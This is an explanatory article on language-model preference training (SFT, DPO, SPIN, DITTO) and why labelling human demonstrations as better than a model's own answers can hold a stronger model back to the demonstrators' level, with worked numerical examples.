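# When a model's answers are better than the human demonstrations it is trained to prefer

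## Demonstrations, preference pairs and how models are trained on them

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on answers that people have written. A crowdworker or an expert writes a response to a prompt, called a *demonstration*, and the model learns to produce similar text. Some methods also pair each demonstration with the model's own answer to the same prompt and label the demonstration as better, although nobody has compared them. These labels are mostly right while the model writes badly, but once it writes better than the people who supplied the demonstrations, they are mostly wrong, and training on them pushes the model away from its better answers.

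*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes several demonstrations written by contractors, one of which contains a factual error. The prompt gives a news passage about US unemployment early in the coronavirus pandemic and asks for one bullet point on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. The contractor's positive point is that the jobless rate fell from 15% in April to 8.4% in August. The negative point reads "Jobless claims have increased from 860,000 to 870,000," but the passage gives the earlier figure as 866,000. The answer is short, on topic and passable despite the wrong number. InstructGPT's answer was worse because it cited no figures and suggested that job gains had grown, when the passage reports that they had slowed.

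Suppose a stronger model receives the same prompt and writes two equally short bullet points with every figure right. A developer who always prefers the demonstration would record the contractor's answer in the training data as the *chosen* response and the model's answer as the *rejected* one. This is a human-over-model pair, in which a demonstration is labeled as better than a model sample without anyone comparing the two. Here the pair is also wrongly ordered, because the rejected response is better.

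### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the response written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response $y$ of $m$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

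Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$. In the training literature, $\pi_\theta$ is called a *policy*. The model answers a prompt by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, and the result is a model sample. A second sample for the same prompt may differ, so "the model's answer" means one sample from a distribution over all possible answers.

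The probability of any particular response is tiny. If the contractor's two bullet points came to 40 tokens and the model gave each token a probability of one half, the whole response would have a probability of about one in a trillion. The formulas below therefore use natural logarithms, which turn long products of small numbers into sums. Training changes $\theta$, and because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one, making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

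### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct use of demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each demonstration given its prompt. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the prompts and demonstrations in the dataset. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Nothing in the loss measures quality. The tokens of "860,000" count towards it exactly as the correct ones do.

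Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of these methods, point out that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrators' distribution of answers and the model's. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Draw answers from the first distribution, ask of each how many times more probable it is under the first than under the second, and average the logarithms of those ratios:

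$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

If 80% of people would give answer A to a question and 20% would give answer B, while the model gives each half the time, the divergence from the people to the model is $0.8 \log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on direction, and the divergence from the model to the people is about 0.22.

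Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers written by people. The loss is high wherever the model gives little probability to something people write, whether that is a good answer or a mistake. It is lowest when the model answers just as the demonstrators do, so SFT on its own tends to hold a model to their level.

The usual source of SFT data has shifted from people to models since InstructGPT. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, that human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT appeared, but that large sets of model-written responses now work best on most tasks. This is some evidence that human authorship is no longer a good indicator of quality, though the two kinds of dataset also differ greatly in size.

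### Preference pairs and reward models

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. A preference pair records such a choice as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked four to nine model samples for each prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labels were noisy, as contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

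To learn from noisy comparisons, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

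Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers commonly take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded preferences likely, with the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ averaged over the pairs. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning: it samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

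$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards odd text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

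Under this procedure, a model's answers can score higher than the human demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the demonstrations scored zero on average, and reinforcement learning could then raise the scores of the model's own answers above zero. Preference reward models are still used where no program can check an answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, uses them as the main reward for open-ended tasks.

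All of this assumes that a person, or a model acting as a judge, compared the two responses. A developer can also assign the labels by rule, and how well that works depends on the rule. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a GPT model a question with its reference answer and asks for an unhelpful reply, which becomes the rejected response. For a question about when Virgin Australia started operating, the chosen response gives the date, 31 August 2000, and the rejected one says that the airline "definitely exists and has airplanes that fly to different places". The label is reliable because the rejected answer was written to be unhelpful. SPIN, a self-play method that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, treats the dataset's answer as chosen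 and the model's own attempt to answer as rejected, so the label is correct only if the dataset's answer is better.

### Direct preference optimization

Many of the methods at issue use the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), or one close to it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They began from the objective above, reward minus a KL charge, whose best solution has a known form:

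$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation and solving for the reward shows that the reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt.

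The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is the *implicit reward*, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the reference policy's:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Putting implicit rewards where the reward model's scores used to stand gives the DPO loss:

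$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

This calculation uses the unemployment example with made-up probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so both ratios are 1, both implicit rewards are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. Suppose that after some updates the probabilities are as follows.

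| | Contractor's answer (chosen) | Model's answer (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Probability under the policy in training | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Ratio | 20 | 0.2 |
| Implicit reward | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.46. Since $\sigma(0.46)$ is about 0.61, the loss is now $-\log 0.61$, or 0.49. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the same probabilities would give a difference of 2.3 and a loss of 0.10.

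The loss, which is the optimizer's only measure of progress, has fallen. But the answer with the correct figures was 5,000 times as probable as the contractor's at the start and is now only 50 times as probable. If the two labels were swapped, the same four probabilities would give a loss of 0.95, higher than at the start, because DPO uses only the label to determine which answer is better.

An update on a single pair tends to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c))$. The weight starts at one half and grows if the rejected response comes to have the higher implicit reward. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one's falling further.

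### Samples from the current model and from other models

It also matters where the two responses come from. Researchers call a response *on-policy* if the model in training generated it and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else. The experiments in *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, used both kinds, with four responses per instruction from the model itself and four from other models. On-policy samples show what the model is inclined to write. An off-policy response may be text that the model would almost never produce, in which case changing its probability may have little effect on the answers users see. Samples gradually stop being on-policy as training continues, because every update changes the model.

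How much this matters is unsettled. According to Lambert, work around Tülu 3, an open model released in November 2024, indicated that at least some responses in a preference dataset should be on-policy. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, open models from 2025, did well when trained on pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected response. Those results instead support the theory that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

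When a human demonstration is preferred over a model sample, the demonstration is off-policy and the sample is on-policy, at least when fresh. The part of the update that lowers probability therefore acts on text the model tends to write. This is a useful correction if the sample is a poor answer, but if the sample is the better answer, the update makes the model less likely to produce it.

### When the human answer is the worse one

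Models began to beat human reference texts on some tasks years ago. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a model with about six billion parameters, small even then, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time. On news articles, which were not part of its fine-tuning data, the same model won only 36% of the time. So even for a single model, a rule that always prefers the human answer will be right on some tasks and wrong on others.

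A human answer that is worse than the model's can still be useful for training. *StalePO* (2026) deals with machine translation, where developers hold archives of corrections that human editors made to the output of older systems. Each correction improved on the text it replaced, so the pair is correctly ordered, but a current model usually translates better than the corrected version. The paper calls these pairs *stale preferences*. Training on them with DPO risks making the translations worse overall, because DPO uses the chosen response as a target. Discarding them would lose information the model lacks, such as how to follow a client's style guide.

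## The assumption that a human demonstration beats a model's answer

Labeling human behavior as better than a model's without comparing the two predates chat assistants. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used this method to train agents to play video games. It helped in three games and hurt in one.

### Automatic labels in Atari games

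The agents could not see the game score. They learned from recordings of an expert game tester and from comparisons between clips, about 1.7 seconds long, of their own play. A reward model trained on the comparisons replaced the score. In most runs, a program judged the clips instead of a human and chose whichever earned more points.

Each agent first imitated the recordings and then played on its own. Ibarz and colleagues drew 500 pairs of clips from this early play for the judge to label. In some runs they also paired each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and automatically labeled the tester's clip as better, which added 1,000 pairs that the judge didn't have to label. The judge labeled another 6,300 pairs during training, but the researchers added no more automatic labels.

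| Game | Tester's average score | Score of agent trained with automatic labels | Effect of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Helped |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Hurt |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | No significant difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | No significant difference |

The automatic labels helped in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, and where the tester was far better than the agent. Many of these labels were probably arbitrary as judgments of single clips. Points are so rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge that the judge rated many pairs of clips as ties, but the automatic labels always marked one clip as better. The labels may still have helped by giving the agent credit for reaching the places the tester reached.

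In Breakout, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks and can score heavily by tunneling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tester never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the harm on the poor demonstrations.

The tester was also worse than the trained agents at Enduro and Pong, yet the automatic labels did no measurable harm there. One likely reason is that these labels covered only the agent's earliest clips, when the tester may still have been the better player. The judge's later comparisons also outnumbered the automatic labels, and the reward model's training allowed for 10% of labels being random.

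An appendix reports two other attempts to make better use of the recordings. Asking the judge to compare pairs of the tester's clips changed nothing. Gradually removing a separate part of the training that made the agent copy the tester's moves improved play in Enduro but worsened it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN applies the same rule to language models, but in every round of training and not just the first. Chen and colleagues start with a model that has already gone through SFT, and reuse the dataset from that stage. Each round has four steps:

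1. The current model writes an answer to every prompt.
2. Each dataset answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer the rejected one.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs.
4. The trained copy replaces the current model, and the next round begins with fresh samples.

If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $y$ for the dataset's answer and $y'$ for the model's, the loss is

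$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and a reference policy that changes each round. Chen and colleagues derive it differently, as a game between two players. One player learns a score that is high for dataset answers and low for the model's answers, so the score estimates whether an answer came from the dataset, not how good it is. The other adjusts the model so that its answers score higher, with a KL penalty for moving too far. The best adjusted model has the same form as the best policy in the derivation of DPO, which lets Chen and colleagues combine the two players' objectives into one loss.

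To justify the labels, Chen and colleagues report a "persistent quality gap" between the dataset's answers and the model's, and illustrate it with a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer names buses, with a disclaimer that it lacks current data. The model's answer gives a figure of 55% for cars and exact figures for other modes. Chen and colleagues object that the percentages may be invented, but they do not establish whether buses or cars is correct, so even this example leaves some doubt about which answer is better.

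Chen and colleagues describe the chosen responses as human, but ChatGPT wrote them. They come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that Ding, Chen and colleagues generated for *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), using one copy of ChatGPT as the user and another as the assistant. The model in training had seven billion parameters and was probably a weaker writer than ChatGPT. SPIN's gains in this experiment are therefore evidence for preferring a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's, but they provide little evidence about human text.

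The same mismatch recurs in later work. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Nvidia's training toolkit in *NeMo-Aligner*. They call the chosen responses human-generated but train on UltraChat. Zeng and colleagues also train the model to prefer UltraChat's answers to its own in every round, though they describe those answers only as demonstrations.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, take their "expert demonstrations" from GPT-5.1 and train a model with three billion parameters. The demonstration is presumably better than the small model's answer in most pairs, but when they applied DPO directly to the small model, the trained model beat the original in only 46.9% of comparisons that had a winner. SFT on the same demonstrations reached 79.0%, and DPO after SFT reached 82.0%.

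### The argument behind the label

The argument for labeling a human demonstration as better than a model's answer is roughly that a person asked for a good answer gives the best one they can, so if the model's answer were better, they would have written that instead. This assumes that the person was trying to write a good answer and could have written the model's. To label a whole dataset this way, a developer must also assume that human answers are better for every prompt, not just on average. To keep doing so round after round, the developer must assume that human answers stay better as the model improves.

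### The person tried to write a good answer

Reference answers often come from work done for another purpose. Xie (2026), in *FormulaSPIN*, trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas on a dataset of about 70,000 questions. The dataset's makers had converted its formulas from existing database queries, so nobody had tried to write the best formula for each question. Xie inspected 500 of the formulas and judged that about 18.3% could be more concise or idiomatic. For example, one reference formula is `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`, while a model after SFT wrote `SUM(A1:A5)`. Both are correct, but most spreadsheet users would prefer the second.

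### The person could have written the model's answer

The Breakout tester was presumably trying to score, but may not have known about tunneling or been able to do it. In that case, the recordings are evidence of the tester's ability, not of a preference for ordinary play over tunneling.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formula that makes the difference precise. They treat human feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, in which better options are more likely:

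$$P(y \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(y)}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa\, r(c)}}$$

Here $r$ is the quality of an option and $\kappa$ is how reliably the person picks the best. With two options and $\kappa = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. When a judge compares two answers, the options are those two answers, and the judge has seen both. When a person writes a demonstration, the options are everything they could have written. Nobody observes that set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person values.

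Suppose a writer can think of two answers to a prompt, with qualities 1 and 2. With $\kappa = 1$, the writer gives the better one 73% of the time. A model then produces an answer with quality 5. Suppose a learning algorithm treats this answer as a third option that the writer rejected. If the writer had really had that option, they would have given the quality-2 answer only about 5% of the time. The algorithm doesn't know the true qualities and infers them from the writer's choice, so it probably underestimates the quality of the model's answer.

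The contractor who wrote 860,000 instead of 866,000 in the InstructGPT example made a different kind of error. The right figure was in the passage, so the contractor could have given the better answer. The formula allows for such mistakes because $\kappa$ is finite, but it doesn't allow for a better answer that the person could not have given.

Jeon and colleagues also describe feedback in which a person sees a robot's attempt and supplies an improved version. The archived translation corrections used to make stale preferences are of this kind, since the editors saw the older text. A human-over-model pair looks the same in a training file, but the person who wrote the demonstration never saw the model's answer.

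*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when the assumed choice set is wrong. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

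They then ran simulations on small grids with lava on some squares. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and a robot inferred the person's goals while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. The table gives the average regret, meaning how much worse the robot did by the person's true goals than if it had assumed the right set. Negative values mean assuming the wrong set happened to help.

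| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often had no effect on the robot's behavior. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In an example of such a case, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had also been available, so it concluded the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

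A pair in which the human demonstration is preferred belongs in the last row if the model's answer is better and the writer could not have produced it. The assumed set contains only the demonstration and the model's answer. Of these two, the person could have written only the demonstration, which is worse. Freedman and colleagues find that inference is worst when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. They suggest assuming a large set, which is more likely to include something worse than the person's choice, but a pair has only two options, the fewest that allow a choice.

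These effects may differ in size for language models. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the sets at random, and each robot learned from a single demonstration, whereas a language model trains on thousands of pairs, many of them correctly ordered.

### What holds on average holds for each prompt

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption openly. Its method, DITTO, trains on model samples "presumed to be inferior" to a handful of demonstrations. The paper defines an expert as someone whose answers earn the highest possible reward on average, so no model can do better on average. It then labels each demonstration as better than each sample, which does not follow from a claim about averages. The paper acknowledges that the comparisons are between policies and not individual examples, and replies that such comparisons have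 worked in earlier research.

Suppose the quality of demonstrations and the quality of model samples are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point, and demonstrations are one point better on average. The model's answer is then better in about 24% of pairs, and labeling the demonstration as better is wrong for all of them.

Xie's formulas show the same pattern. Xie says the reference formulas are typically more concise and idiomatic than other formulas that give the same result, which supports the label as a rule about style. But 18.3% of the references could be improved, so this is not true of every reference.

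### What held at the start holds later

If the model in that calculation improves by one point, half of the labels are wrong, and if it improves by two, 76% are. Ibarz and colleagues limited this risk by attaching automatic labels only to clips from early in training. SPIN samples new answers each round from a model that is meant to have improved, and labels them all as worse than the dataset's answers. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorems describe a model that approaches the dataset's distribution of answers, so they do not cover a model that starts out better than the dataset.

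In Xie's figures, the labels become less reliable over four rounds of a modified version of SPIN. In the first round, 71.4% of the model's formulas were identical to the reference, and another 12.5% were different but gave the same result. By the fourth round, these shares were 76.1% and 12.2%. So among the formulas that differed from the reference, the share giving the correct result rose from 44% to 51%. Ordinary SPIN would reject every formula that differed, including the correct ones. It might also reject `SUM(A1:A5)` for one question and prefer it for another. Xie blames such contradictions for the decline after the first round of ordinary SPIN.

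Some declines in later rounds have causes other than wrong labels. DITTO's results also worsened after more than six rounds, and Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible with so few demonstrations.

### Goals for which the human text is right by definition

DITTO was designed to make a model write like a particular person, so a model's answer can't be a better example of the style than that person's own writing. Human answers are also the standard for a model built to predict what people would say, such as one that simulates answers to a survey. An answer that is more accurate or polished than people would give is a mistake for such a model.

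Shaikh and colleagues tested this with 16 people, who each supplied four sample emails and then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. Emails from a small model trained with DITTO won 68.8% of their comparisons. GPT-4, a far stronger model, won 27.3% when given only a description of the task. Participants could start their samples from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of it, so even these demonstrations were not purely human.

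The definition covers only style. If the author's email gives the wrong date for a meeting and the model's version gives the right one, the label still trains the model to prefer the author's email.

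## Why matching demonstrations holds a model to the demonstrator's quality

SFT and SPIN both train a model to give each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. A model that does this gives answers that are, on average, only as good as the demonstrators'. Matching the demonstrators therefore improves a model that was worse than them, but makes a better model worse.

For SFT, the argument is short. Let $r(x,y)$ be the quality of an answer and $\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that a demonstrator gives it. A model's average quality on a prompt is

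$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

At the minimum of the SFT loss, where $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$, this sum is the demonstrators' own average.

Real training stops before a model fully matches the demonstrations, so the model may keep some of its earlier habits, good and bad. The ceiling therefore applies to a model that has reached a full match, but not necessarily to every model before that point.

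Changing how SFT measures the difference between the model and the demonstrators doesn't let the model exceed their quality. Standard SFT minimizes the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model, and Zeng and colleagues describe a variant that minimizes the divergence from the model to the demonstrators. Under the variant, a model that can't match every demonstration concentrates on some of the common answers instead of spreading probability over all of them. But a model flexible enough to match the demonstrators will do so under either method, because both divergences are zero when the two distributions are the same.

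### Where SPIN stops

In Theorem 5.2 of their paper on SPIN, Chen and colleagues assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the dataset's distribution exactly. They prove that if the model already has that distribution, no change to it can lower the loss. The dataset's answer and the model's answer in each pair then come from the same distribution, so for any two answers, each is equally likely to be the dataset's, and a model gains nothing by favoring one of them.

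If the distributions differ, the theorem guarantees that a lower loss exists for a suitable choice of $\lambda$, which plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO, so there is still room for training to reduce the loss.

Theorem 5.4 gives the destination of each round, assuming that the model can represent it and that training finds the lowest possible loss:

$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\lambda}$$

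The formula follows from counting pairs. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected turns up with probability $\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(b)$, and the opposite pair with probability $\pi_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(a)$. The loss is lowest when the difference between the two implicit rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. That holds for every two answers if the implicit reward of each is

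$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant for the prompt. In SPIN the implicit reward is also $\lambda \log (\pi_{\theta_{t+1}} / \pi_{\theta_t})$. Setting the two equal and solving for $\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}$ gives the theorem.

Training makes an answer more probable if the demonstrators give it at a higher rate than the model does, and less probable if they give it at a lower rate. The answer's quality doesn't change this, so training has the same effect on an excellent answer that people rarely write as on an equally rare bad one.

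Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and they suggest getting past it with a target that changes over time.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with qualities 10, 7 and 4. The demonstrators usually give the middle one, while the model gives the best answer half the time. The table shows what Theorem 5.4 predicts with $\lambda = 2$.

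| Quality of answer | Demonstrators | Model at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **Average quality** | **6.4** | **8.2** | **7.2** | **6.7** |

With $\lambda = 2$, each round multiplies the model's probability for an answer by the square root of the ratio in the formula. For the best answer, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and its square root is about 0.45, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The same step gives 0.49 and 0.17 for the other two answers. Dividing all three by their total, 0.89, makes them sum to one. A third round lowers the average to about 6.6, and further rounds move it towards 6.4.

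The best answer becomes less likely during training because it is labeled "rejected" in 88% of the pairs that match it with the middle answer. The model gives the best answer and the demonstrator the middle one in 30% of all pairs, while the reverse happens in only 4%. Overall, the worse answer is ranked higher in 57% of pairs and the better one in 11%, and the remaining 32% contain the same answer twice.

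The same formula improves a weaker model. A model that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 has an average quality of about 5.4, which rises to 5.9 after one round.

The size of $\lambda$ determines how fast the model moves. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's and the demonstrators' log probabilities by $1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ the model reaches the demonstrators' distribution in one round, with $\lambda = 2$ half the gap remains after each round, and with $\lambda = 5$ four-fifths remains. Below 0.5, each round overshoots so far that the gap grows, and the model never converges.

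Chen and colleagues used 0.1 until the last round and then 5.0. In the three-answer example, an exact round at 0.1 would put more than 99% of the probability on the worst answer, because the model produces that answer least often relative to the demonstrators. Their experiments showed no shift that large, presumably because a low learning rate and two passes over the data left each round far from the lowest possible loss. The theorem predicts the direction of training better than the size of its steps.

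A model trained with SPIN can rise above the ceiling before falling back, so an early gain doesn't prove that the ceiling is absent. Suppose the model and the demonstrators each give a good answer, of quality 10, 40% of the time. The rest of their answers have quality 4, but the demonstrators give bad answer A 59% of the time and bad answer B 1% of the time, while the model gives A 1% of the time and B 59%. Both average 6.4. After one round with $\lambda = 2$, the model's average rises to 8.3, because the good answer is the only one that both gave often. After two rounds it is 7.7, and it then falls back towards 6.4.

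### Averaging out the demonstrators' mistakes

Some models trained only to imitate do outperform every person they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models (50 million parameters) on records of online chess games. Each model learned to predict the text of the moves, using only games between players below a certain rating. It was not given a picture of the board or the rules.

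The result depended on *temperature*, a setting developers choose for generating text. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely options, and near zero the model almost always picks the top one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

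Zhang and colleagues explain the gains as a majority vote. Weak players often know the right move and blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position can be better than any one player's usual choice. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's top choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Games by players rated up to 1500 were less varied, which may be why voting added little there.

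Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every expert is equally likely to answer each prompt, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 never beats the best expert on average. At low temperature it can, provided that the most common answers are good enough. This improvement comes from how the model is sampled and not from the loss, so the limit set by matching demonstrations still holds.

In the three-answer example, a perfect copy of the demonstrators averages 6.4 at temperature 1 and 7 near temperature 0, where it always gives the middle answer. Near temperature 0, the starting model always gives the best answer and scores 10. After one round of SPIN, its most likely answer is the middle one, so it scores 7. That round therefore lowers the score by three points near temperature 0, compared with one point at temperature 1.

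Voting would probably fix a slip like the InstructGPT contractor's 860,000, since other contractors would be unlikely to misread the passage in the same way, but it can't fix a mistake that most people share. If the demonstrators gave the worst of the three answers 60% of the time, a low temperature would make the model give it every time. Zhang and colleagues say their results aren't evidence of a model finding solutions beyond human experts.

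### Combining what different experts know

The proof about temperature 1 assumes that every expert answers every kind of prompt equally often. Real experts mostly write about their own subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each write answers of quality 9 in their own field and 3 in the other's. Each would average 6 over an even mix of legal and medical prompts. But if each writes demonstrations only in their own field, the demonstrations average 9, and so does a model that matches them.

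In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on paragraphs about fictional people and places written by simulated experts. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but tended to write about what they knew. With enough experts, the model completed nearly all the facts correctly. It was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

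A model can be better overall than each person who wrote its demonstrations and still be no better than the demonstrations. Suppose a lawyer writes the legal answers and a doctor writes the medical ones. A model that matches both is better overall than either of them, but its legal answers are no better than the lawyer's and its medical answers are no better than the doctor's. Each preference pair ranks the human answer in the dataset above the model's answer to the same question, so training on these pairs still limits the model to the quality of the demonstrations.

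Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that city. Answering who governs the person's birthplace requires both facts. A model with one billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%.

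Here the model gives better answers than any of its demonstrators could write, so imitation can produce a better answer than its sources. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which covers only prompts that have demonstrations. If a developer later collected poor human answers to these questions and trained the model to prefer them to its own, training would still pull the model's answers towards the human ones.

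### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

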